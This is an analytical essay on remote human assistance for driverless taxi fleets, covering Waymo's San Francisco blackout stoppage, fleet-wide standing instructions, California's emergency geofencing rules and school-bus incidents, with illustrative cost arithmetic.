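In 2023, Cruise had roughly one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. Slashdot specifies that the company was counting cars on the road. The estimate of 23 cars per agent puts Waymo's ratio close to Cruise's, while the figure of 43 would suggest that Waymo's agents cover more than twice as many cars.

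Cruise's cars spent 2% to 4% of their driving time in remote sessions, so its ratio of cars to agents also gives a rough estimate of how busy the agents were. An agent would have been in a session 30% of the time with 15 cars at 2%, and 80% of the time with 20 cars at 4%. The lower part of that range fits better with Vogt's comment about overstaffing and with the claim that agents answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds.

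These figures are from a fleet that no longer runs. Cruise grounded its driverless cars after a collision injured a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and the disclosures came that November.

Waymo's February figures are also becoming outdated. At that time it provided just over 400,000 rides a week across all its cities. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported from state data that by September it was providing about 357,000 a week in California alone. Waymo had also launched in more places. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas at the start of September and noted that Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes secret. Dividing the autumn's rides by February's 70 agents would be a mistake, because the company said it adjusts staffing as request rates change.

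The request rate could rise or fall as a fleet grows. Waymo told the senator that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile. But new cities bring unfamiliar roads and local habits, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations their software isn't prepared for. A fleet's average rate could rise for a while after a launch in a new city, even if its software was improving everywhere.

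### The dispute over request rates

Senator Markey asked the seven companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance, for example per mile or per trip, and how often the human's input changes the vehicle's plan. None of them gave a rate.

Waymo gave the fullest explanation. It argued in its letter that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well the ADS performs, since the ADS resolves most of them alone. It also called the data a trade secret that would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because a regulator should be able to learn something from data that would tell competitors so much.

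May Mobility replied that its rate changes constantly and that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so publishing it could mislead people. It also claimed confidentiality. Nuro cited security, privacy and proprietary information. Tesla left out the question and referred generally to trade secrets. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, but offered the senator's staff a private briefing on operational details. Motional and Zoox gave neither a rate nor a reason for withholding it.

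Senator Edward J. Markey's office replied that the companies were hiding information that lawmakers, regulators and the public need to judge the risks. It criticised Tesla most, partly because Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely and partly because of what it called the company's history of misleading consumers about autonomy. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency", asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and began work on legislation.

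The companies are right that the number of requests alone can mislead. A car designed to double-check its decisions makes more requests than one with fewer safeguards, and a car makes none when its software is wrong but doesn't register any uncertainty. A low rate is therefore weak evidence of safety. But May Mobility's complaint about standards is a reason to agree on a definition, such as the number of requests agents answer per 1,000 miles. Disclosure is possible, since Cruise published approximate figures in 2023 under pressure from news reports.

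Motional came closest to giving a number. Static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its interactions in 2022 and 6% in 2026, but the total number of interactions could have changed by very different amounts. Suppose there were 1,000 interactions in 2022, 900 of them about obstacles. If the other 100 stayed the same, a 6% share would mean the total fell to about 106. But the total could also still be 1,000, with 60 about obstacles and 940 about other things.

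How close the agents are to overload matters more to other road users than the average request rate. A team that is busy 30% of the time can handle more than three times as many requests, while a team that is busy 80% of the time reaches its limit when requests rise by a quarter. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. It could publish how long its cars wait for an agent in the busiest hour of the month without disclosing the content of the requests.

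## Setting behaviour for many vehicles at once

When a company's cars all meet the same problem, it can bring in more remote agents, or it can decide once how the cars should respond and send that instruction to the whole fleet. Waymo apparently had no way to send a fleet-wide instruction for dark traffic signals in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco overloaded its remote agents and left cars stopped in junctions.

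### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the city, and traffic signals went dark along major roads. Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car that requested a confirmation check stayed where it was until a remote agent replied.

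The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the city's answer in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), and press reports by Smart Cities Dive (2025) and Mission Local (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins, and peaks about two hours later |
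| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | The city tells driverless-car companies to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car then blocks a fire unit |
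| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall |
| Soon after 7 pm | Waymo announces the suspension |

The surge came surprisingly late, as the cars had been crossing dark signals since the early afternoon. According to the Voice of San Francisco, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that the early hours had gone fairly smoothly. He said the scale of the blackout and the cars' caution at fully dark junctions eventually produced more requests than the agents could handle. Five o'clock was also around sunset, when it is harder to tell an unlit signal from one the cameras have missed, though Waymo did not name darkness as a cause.

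Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, for a total of at least 53 hours. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other 63 cases, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for a confirmation. The company declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that it had at first also withheld the number of stops.

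The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of them, once for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the roads, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

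When Waymo suspended rides, it directed the whole fleet to pull over and park so that staff could bring the cars back to depots in waves. But the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. A car boxed in at a junction can't pull over immediately. Waymo also let passengers finish their trips, because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations safely.

### Explanations of the failure

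Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought the company couldn't cope with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble.

Waymo's own timeline partly supports this. Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and the company has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The city's records suggest that the warning signs came earlier, because dispatchers began calling the hotline at about 3 pm. Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours.

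Management and software are harder to separate than Koopman suggests. The software sent the confirmation requests, but managers had decided to keep that precaution, which dated from Waymo's early deployment, when the fleet was much smaller.

Mary Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that the outage was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she called for federal regulation to guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure.

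Trained backup staff who could start within minutes would have shortened the wait. But confirming thousands of times that the power is out is a poor use of staff. The better argument for Cummings's proposal is that some emergencies will raise questions for which nobody has prepared a common answer.

Before Waymo explained the delays, Bryant Walker Smith offered three guesses in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The blackout might have cut the mobile connection, the cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested, or the company might have sorted and assigned requests badly when it had too many. Smith warned that poor sorting could cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone.

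Later evidence best fits the last guess. Waymo confirmed a backlog, and SFCTA reports that the company has since created a triage system for operational problems. The mobile network may also have contributed. In an article reposted by LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson attributed some delays to the outage's effect on local connectivity, but in its January filing the company blamed the number of requests. Waymo has published nothing that would show whether rejected advice played a part.

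Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If three cars are stuck in a row, answering the rear car's request doesn't help until the front car moves. A system that handles requests one by one in order of arrival may therefore use an agent's time on a car that can't move yet. Smith's point also applies to standing instructions. If all three cars receive permission to cross at the same time, each can go as soon as its way is clear.

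### One fact instead of many confirmations

Three days after the blackout, Waymo promised to send its whole fleet information about regional outages. By the end of January, it had a system to "mark a region experiencing a blackout" and so reduce the number of requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quoted Jain as saying that the company can now communicate with the fleet during a regional outage, and that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

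In December, the cars sometimes could not determine with enough confidence that the four-way-stop rule applied. When a camera detects no lit lamp, the signal may be dead, or a lorry may be blocking the view of a working one. Dead signals are rare on a normal day, so it makes sense to check.

Suppose one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day. The car recognises 99% of dark signals, and mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one. When it classifies a signal as dark, the chance that it is right is

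$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.99}{0.001 \times 0.99 + 0.999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.50$$

This is no better than a coin toss, and a request to an agent is sensible. Now suppose the car is in a district where 80% of signals have lost power. With the same cameras and the same error rates, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.99}{0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.001} \approx 0.9997$$

Once one person has confirmed that a district has no power and has told every car there, each car can treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop without requesting guidance.

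These figures are invented, and Waymo has not explained how its software uses the marking, but they show why a fact about a region can replace many confirmations without better cameras. Even with that fact, a car may not be able to simply take turns at a dark junction. Police officers directed traffic at some of them during the blackout, and a car has to follow the officer there.

### The parts of a standing instruction

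Marking a blackout is the closest documented example of a standing instruction in a robotaxi fleet. California's rules for keeping driverless vehicles away from emergencies are another close example. The table shows what is known about both, along with an illustrative design, not announced by any company, for handling dark traffic signals.

| Part | Waymo's blackout marking | California's avoidance areas | Illustrative design |
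|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A dark signal in a marked region | An emergency | All signals facing the car are dark and nobody is directing traffic |
| Area | A region with a blackout | An address, junction, coordinates or similar | Streets without power on the utility's map |
| Duration | Not published | Set by an official, who can extend it | 30 minutes, renewable |
| Permitted behaviour | Cross as at a four-way stop, with fewer requests | Leave or avoid the area | Cross as at a four-way stop without a request |
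| Onboard checks | Not published | Not specified | A lit signal or a police officer overrides the instruction |
| Who may issue it | Not published | Dispatchers, police and other first responders | A supervisor, after a colleague has checked it |
| Withdrawal | Not published | Ends at the set time | One message, which each car acknowledges |

The triggering condition needs the most care because the car has to recognise it without help. "When every signal facing you is dark" works better than "when the power is out" because a car that can't detect a power cut can still check the signals with its cameras. A good condition also limits the harm from errors in the marked area. If the area includes a street that still has power, a car that detects a green light there will obey it.

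The behaviour should be as limited as the problem allows. An ADS that is permitted to cross without confirmation is still responsible for stopping, taking its turn and watching for pedestrians. An instruction to "clear the junction quickly" would be worse because it might also affect how large a gap the car accepts.

A car that has lost its connection can't receive a message withdrawing an instruction. Acknowledgements show which cars still have the old instruction, and an expiry time ends it in cars that can't reply.

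Waymo has published much less about authority, expiry and withdrawal than about the behaviour itself. It has incident managers on duty day and night, so it may well have internal procedures for all three, but the city can't plan around procedures it doesn't know.

### Road closures and emergency avoidance areas

A road closure is simpler to share than a rule for crossing junctions, because each car only has to plan another route. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that it has a process for continually updating its maps as roads change, using reliable public information where appropriate. The article sets no deadline for adding a particular closure to the maps.

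Section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which took effect on 1 July 2026, lets an emergency response official send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies a location and directs vehicles to leave or avoid it (FindLaw, 2025). The company then has two minutes to issue that direction to its fleet. The official must state an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and may extend it.

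This lets someone outside the company issue a standing instruction. A dispatcher who learns of a gas leak can redirect hundreds of cars without speaking to a remote agent or waiting for a car to discover the leak. Officials must first notify the company that they intend to use the system, and the company then has 30 business days to give them the information they need.

The statute gives the company two minutes to send the direction to its cars, but it sets no time by which the area must be empty. A car five streets away can change its route as soon as it receives the direction, but one stuck behind a fire engine may be unable to leave.

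The law relies on people to deal with cars that are already in the way. A company must answer its emergency phone line within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 30-second limit with the roughly 50 minutes a dispatcher had spent on the line in December.

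The city sent "avoid the area" messages before the law took effect, but they didn't always work. It sent two about the fire near Grant Avenue, at 5:32 and 5:37 pm. At 5:53 pm, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo about the car blocking the street. Under the new rules, Waymo would have had to issue a direction by 5:34 pm. That might have kept the car off Grant Avenue if it was still on its way, but would have done little if it had already stopped there.

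An earlier draft of the state's regulations would have banned driverless vehicles from an avoidance area until the agency that sent the message authorised them to return (California DMV, 2026, marked-up text). The adopted definition, in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, only requires the company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for the stated time. The DMV says it made the change after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the statute.

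Under the draft, if an official forgot to reopen a street, cars would have stayed away longer than necessary. Under the adopted rule, cars may come back while firefighters are still working if a fire outlasts the official's estimate and the official forgets to extend the message. The adopted text also doesn't mention ending an avoidance area early. A fixed duration is easier for a company to automate, but the draft's default was safer for fires.

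The regulations require companies to certify compliance only for vehicles under 10,001 pounds. The statute exempts heavier commercial trucks from some of its other requirements, such as the two-way voice device, but not from geofencing messages.

### When the shared instruction is wrong

The main objection to standing instructions is that a mistake in one can misdirect every car at once, instead of just the car affected when an agent misjudges a single junction.

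Suppose agents wrongly approve 1% of crossings and their mistakes are independent. In 7,000 crossings, they would make about 70 mistakes, and almost never more than 100. If one instruction instead covers all 7,000 crossings and has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average is still 70 wrongly approved crossings per blackout. But 99 blackouts out of 100 would have none, and the other would have 7,000.

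A city can deal with 70 mistakes spread over an evening much more easily than with thousands of the same kind. The objection therefore holds even if a standing instruction is as accurate as the agents it replaces.

But mistakes in individual cases aren't fully independent. Agents have the same training and look at the same displays, and a misleading map could fool many of them. When requests pile up, the agents are all under pressure at once. In December, late answers alone were enough to make cars across the city block streets. If someone is watching the fleet, one faulty instruction is also easier to notice and correct than 70 scattered mistakes.

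The blackout marking could cause a shared error if nobody removes it after the power returns. With the error rates in the earlier example, a car still mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one. If 800 cars each pass 20 signals an hour, that happens 16 times an hour across the fleet. Each time, the car treats the junction as a four-way stop, even though drivers on the other road may have a green light. Without the marking, it would have requested confirmation.

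Limiting the instruction to one district would put fewer cars at risk, but cars just outside the boundary would still have to request confirmation. It works better to let a car skip the confirmation only when it has a clear view of at least two signal heads and both are dark, because a single lorry is then less likely to cause a mistake. Cars with a poor view can still send a request to an agent, who now has far fewer to answer.

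Waymo could also test an instruction on a tenth of its cars first. If the 7,000 crossings in December were spread evenly between 1 pm and 6 pm, a tenth of the fleet would have made 50 crossings in about 20 minutes. There was time for this test, because the requests didn't surge until about 5 pm.

A trial of 50 crossings has about a 92% chance of revealing an instruction that causes trouble one time in 20, but only a 5% chance of revealing one that causes trouble one time in 1,000. Staged release is therefore good at catching an instruction that makes cars block junctions, but bad at catching one that occasionally causes a crash. Simulation and careful review have to deal with the rare cases before an emergency begins. Staged release makes no sense for an avoidance area around a fire, because every car has to avoid the area immediately.

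An expiry time limits how long an outdated instruction can do harm, but it can also cause problems. If the mobile network fails during a blackout, cars can't receive a renewal. Once their permission to cross without confirmation expires, they go back to asking agents they can't reach, and the December jam could happen again. What a car does by default when it can't get a renewal should depend on the instruction and on what the car can still check. At dark signals, a car that has lost its connection might keep the permission for a while but use it only where it has an excellent view, and otherwise pull over before the junction.

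The last protection is for the ADS to refuse an instruction, as it can refuse an agent's suggestion. This helps with hazards the car can detect, such as a lit signal or a police officer in the junction, but not with a gas leak or a fire around the corner that it can't detect. Refusal can also leave cars stuck, which Smith worried would happen when cars reject advice. In a fleet with identical software, the cars would all make the same mistaken refusal.

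Permissions need these protections more than restrictions do. A permission to cross can put cars in front of traffic if it is mistaken, so it needs a strict condition and strong onboard checks. Mistakenly telling cars to avoid a street usually just delays them, so it is reasonable to let a dispatcher issue that kind of order quickly. But an order to leave one street could also cause harm by sending a hundred cars down the next one, which ambulances may be using.

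### Stoppages since the blackout

San Francisco has had other mass stoppages since Waymo changed its system. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 were stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours.

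Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the cars had trouble with the crowds and traffic even before the fireworks began. By the end of the show, they had stopped in travel lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including FIFA World Cup games.

The jam counts against Waymo's promise of better emergency procedures. Whatever the company had changed since December, it didn't keep dozens of cars out of the area or get them out promptly. The jam is little evidence either way on whether the blackout marking works, because dark signals were not the reported cause.

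Waymo said that unplanned road closures contributed to the congestion, according to Gazetteer SF. Underscore SF (2026) countered that the city had announced many of the closures weeks in advance. If so, Waymo could have entered those closures into its system before the day of the show and stopped sending cars into the park well before the show ended. If some closures really were unplanned, the first car to reach one could have sent a warning to the others. In either case, a shared instruction would have been most useful early on, because a car with a flat battery can't move in response to it.

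California's geofencing rules had been in force for three days, but they don't fit planned events well. The statute defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence, and an Independence Day fireworks display is scheduled in advance. Officials might have been able to send a geofencing message once the gridlock threatened essential services, but by then many cars could not have left.

Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described a chain reaction like the one Smith saw in December. When the first in a line of driverless cars can't handle a situation, Gebler told KQED, "the rest turn into paperweights". An instruction to the fleet can prevent this if it stops more cars from joining the line, but once the line has formed, someone has to get the front car moving.

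Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin announced a federal bill to hold companies accountable for their hotlines and for training first responders (KQED, *'Waymo' Coordination Needed*, 2026). Better hotlines would help a dispatcher reach the company sooner, but the company would still need a way to move the cars.

On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck at flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The December pause also came after cars had already blocked traffic. Sharing information works well in a flood because a warning from one car that meets deep water can keep all the others off that street. Sharing permission to drive through the water would be far riskier, since the depth one car measured may be wrong for the next street, or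 for the same street ten minutes later.

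## When a human decision bears on safety and when on efficiency

In their letters to Senator Markey, the seven companies presented remote assistance as a way to get a vehicle moving again and left collision avoidance to the automated driving system (ADS). Zoox wrote that its tacticians don't have to respond in real time to prevent a crash, and Motional wrote that its remote help is not a failsafe. On this view, a slow or wrong answer wastes time but doesn't endanger anyone.

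The companies are right that safety does not depend on a remote human in the last second before a collision. A Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica in January 2026 had already braked to under 6 mph without remote help, according to the company's account in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026).

But many decisions that affect whether somebody gets hurt come earlier, such as whether to enter a junction or drive past a stopped bus. In their letters, the companies describe remote staff as having some part in safety. Waymo's cars send requests even when they could proceed, which the company called "a helpful safety redundancy". It also described its 2 mph tool for moving a car out of a fast lane as an additional safeguard. Tesla wants its staff to be able to move a car in "a compromising position".

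One way to classify a decision is by what a wrong or late answer would cause. The decision bears on safety if the error or delay makes an injury more likely, inside or outside the car, and on efficiency if it wastes only time and money. For example, if an agent wrongly reports that a loading school bus has no active signals, the car may drive past children. If an agent wrongly reports that a clean cabin is dirty, the car makes a needless trip to the depot.

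### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side, were extended. The street has two lanes in each direction and no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop.

The NTSB has published a preliminary account of what followed, based partly on video. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

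The Waymo car was in a safe state when it sent the question. It had no passenger to deliver, and the law required the drivers behind it to wait too. If the agent had correctly replied "yes", the car would have stayed where it was. Only a "no" could change that, and the agent's "no" sent the car past the bus. The ADS can reject an unsafe path, but the lane ahead was probably clear, and the agent's mistake was about whether the car was allowed to use it.

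Neither distance nor a foreign licence explains this error, although much of the concern in Congress has been about Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who work up to 8,500 miles away and hold Philippine driving licences. The agent in this case was in Michigan, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved, so the answer had not gone out of date. The agent also didn't need to know Texas law, only to recognise a school bus and its signals.

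The NTSB has not explained why the agent replied "No". The question's wording may have contributed, because it covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. An agent who couldn't see the lights clearly would have needed a third option, such as "can't tell", and the NTSB account doesn't mention one. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage quick answers, although agents who make mistakes lose their certification until they retrain.

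Other traffic may also have misled the agent. Five human drivers passed the bus illegally, and passing cars can make it look as if the bus isn't loading. According to Shepardson, the passing cars prompted the Waymo car to send its question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

### Leaving a safe stop

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses for another reason that didn't involve a remote agent. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the ADS has features meant to keep the car from obstructing public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were obstructing it or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

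The company corrected this by making the ADS prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of the way. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. The fault was a conflict between safety and efficiency, because a feature meant to keep traffic moving had overridden a safe stop, and every car with that software had the same fault.

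In an earlier case in Atlanta, a car stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off, according to the NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a car in Austin stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street. Both cars were right to stop, and the danger began when they set off again. The same is true of the January incident, except that a person's answer prompted the car to leave.

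Waymo argued in its recall report that a car driving past a stopped school bus can still use all its sensors to detect people. This reduces the risk and may help explain why no known passing has ended in a collision. But a bus can hide a child who is about to step into the road, as a double-parked SUV hid the girl in Santa Monica, and a car that has stopped for the bus doesn't have to react when the child appears.

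The federal investigations are still open. The NTSB has added another school bus incident from 25 March 2026 to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the January incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished updating its cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential, and neither agency has published how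 many followed an agent's answer, so the January error could be a rare lapse or one of many.

Mistakes like this are hard for outsiders to detect because they usually don't cause a crash. Koopman points out that most of the reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. Senator Markey had asked the companies to describe any crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Five weeks after its agent's mistake in Austin, Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality.

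### When stopping is the danger

A stopped car can also put people at risk, so the school bus case does not justify keeping a car stopped whenever the right action is uncertain.

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others in central Austin. The first emergency call came at 1:58 am, according to The Austin Chronicle. An ambulance commander later told a city council meeting that about eight minutes after the call, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route.

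Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that the car was picking up a passenger near the scene and had stopped sideways while attempting a U-turn. About 30 seconds into a bystander's video, a police officer arrived and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo's staff. The officer took about another 30 seconds to get into the driver's seat, then spent nearly a minute switching off the ADS and driving the car into a parking garage with Waymo's help. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

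The ambulance service said that the obstruction had no significant effect on patient care, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). That was partly luck, because the ambulance had another way through. Although the car blocked an ambulance on its way to people with gunshot wounds, it met the companies' standard for safe driving because it didn't collide with anything.

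The published accounts don't establish whether the car had requested remote help before the officer contacted Waymo. A good agent might have seen that the car needed to finish its turn, or back up and clear the street. But the agent could only have suggested a path, and the ADS may have struggled to follow it through the crowd. First responders told Austin officials about videos of Waymo cars freezing in heavy foot traffic and failing to recognise hand signals, according to Hoodline's *Robotaxis stall in Austin floodwaters as cops, feds and lawmakers pile on* (2026).

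A car stopped in a fast lane endangers its passengers and the drivers behind it. On a railway crossing, there is even less time for a remote human to advise the car. On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped between the tracks and a lowered crossing arm as a train went past. The arm was resting on the car's roof, according to The Independent's *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm* (2026). Waymo said the light had turned red and the car had braked to stop before the crossing without being hit from behind, KNUE reports.

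In Phoenix two months earlier, a Waymo taxi stopped on light-rail tracks as a train approached, and its passenger got out. The taxi then continued along the tracks near another train, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541*. There was no collision.

### When a request is worth the wait

A driverless car's request for help from a remote human can be harmful at a school bus and too slow on a railway track, but it is often useful at roadworks. Simple arithmetic can help designers decide when a car should request help.

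Suppose a car can either proceed on its own judgement or wait for an agent's answer and then proceed. Let $p$ be the chance of a harmful mistake if it proceeds alone, and $q$ the chance of one if it follows the agent's answer. $L$ is the average loss from a mistake, $w$ is the cost of each second of waiting, and $T$ is the number of seconds until the answer arrives. Proceeding alone has an expected cost of $pL$, and asking has an expected cost of $qL + wT$. Asking is therefore better when

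$$(p-q)L > wT$$

We can measure the loss from a mistake in seconds of delay, as the longest wait we would accept to prevent it. Suppose the car makes a mistake 2% of the time alone and 0.5% of the time with help, and each second of waiting counts as a loss of 1.

| Average loss from a mistake | Longest wait worth accepting | If the answer takes 10 seconds | If the answer takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
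| 10,000 seconds | 150 seconds | Ask | Proceed alone |
| 1,000,000 seconds | 15,000 seconds, or just over four hours | Ask | Ask |

The loss is an average over all mistakes, including those that hurt nobody. A loss of 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, might be about right for a scraped bumper. If one wrongful passing in 1,000 injured a child, an average loss of a million seconds would put the loss for that injury at a billion seconds, or about 32 years of waiting. A million seconds for the injury itself would be less than 12 days, which seems far too little.

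The companies in effect assume that the loss is small for every question an agent answers. If that were true, a car facing a ten-minute queue for help should usually drive on without it. That might be reasonable for a car choosing between two lanes at roadworks, but it would be reckless for one that couldn't tell whether children were crossing.

The agent also has to be more accurate than the car on the particular question, or asking isn't worth even a one-second wait. Average accuracy isn't much help, because an agent who is excellent at interpreting traffic cones may be poor at spotting a bus's flashing lights on video. A company should therefore measure $p$ and $q$ separately for each type of question.

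The penalty for waiting varies too. If a car holds up 20 people, each second might carry a penalty of 20 instead of 1. With a loss of 10,000, the longest acceptable wait then falls from 150 seconds to 7.5. When many cars request help at once, the wait $T$ gets longer, and $q$ may rise if agents start to rush, which would reduce the benefit of asking.

### The option of staying stopped

A third option for a car that has already stopped is to wait until the situation resolves itself. If that takes $S$ seconds, the loss is $wS$, where $w$ must now include any danger the stopped car creates as well as the delay.

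The table uses the same error rates for four situations and assumes an agent who answers in ten seconds. The losses and waiting costs are invented, but they show how the best choice changes.

| Situation | Loss from a mistake | Cost per second of waiting | Time until it resolves itself | Cost of proceeding alone | Cost of asking | Cost of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery van blocking a quiet street | 10,000 | 1 | 10 minutes | 200 | 60 | 600 |
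| School bus picking up children | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 minute | 20,000 | 5,010 | 60 |
| Car blocking an ambulance, nobody nearby on foot | 10,000 | 50 | 3 minutes | 200 | 550 | 9,000 |
| Car blocking an ambulance, people running past | 1,000,000 | 50 | 3 minutes | 20,000 | 5,500 | 9,000 |

Under the original inequality, which compares only the first two options, the car should ask at the school bus. But asking has more than 80 times the expected loss of staying stopped. Asking would do as well only if the agent were wrong less than once in 20,000 answers, which is a lot to expect of someone looking at a video for a few seconds. The car can also detect for itself when the wait is over, because the bus's lights stop flashing and its stop arms fold away.

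A car that never asked for help could stop for an empty school bus parked at the kerb and wait there all afternoon. The car could instead wait two minutes before sending a request. Most ordinary pick-ups would be over by then, so agents would receive fewer questions about buses that were still loading.

A time limit should only trigger a question, not give the car permission to leave, because some pick-ups take much longer. Another of the Austin incidents the NTSB is investigating involved a bus on a special-needs route, where helping a child in a wheelchair on board could take several minutes.

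A car blocking an ambulance should move out of the way at once if nobody is on foot nearby, even at some risk of a scrape. If people are running past, it is worth having a human look first, but only if the answer comes quickly. In the example, asking is no better than staying put once the answer takes 80 seconds. A request from a car near an emergency should therefore go to the front of the queue, ahead of questions about cones or dirty cabins.

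None of this arithmetic works well on a railway track, because the harm from waiting jumps from close to zero while no train is coming to enormous once one arrives, rather than rising steadily.

### Questions to settle in advance

A standing instruction removes the wait for an agent. If the instruction is wrong in a proportion $r$ of the cases it covers, its expected cost is $rL$ per case. It does better than asking when

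$$(r-q)L < wT$$

The instruction can therefore be somewhat less accurate than an agent and still be the better choice. The table shows how much less accurate it can be, again with a waiting cost of 1 per second.

| Average loss from a mistake | If agents answer in 10 seconds | If agents answer in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seconds | 1 extra mistake in 1,000 cases | 60 extra mistakes in 1,000 cases |
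| 1,000,000 seconds | 1 extra mistake in 100,000 cases | 60 extra mistakes in 100,000 cases |

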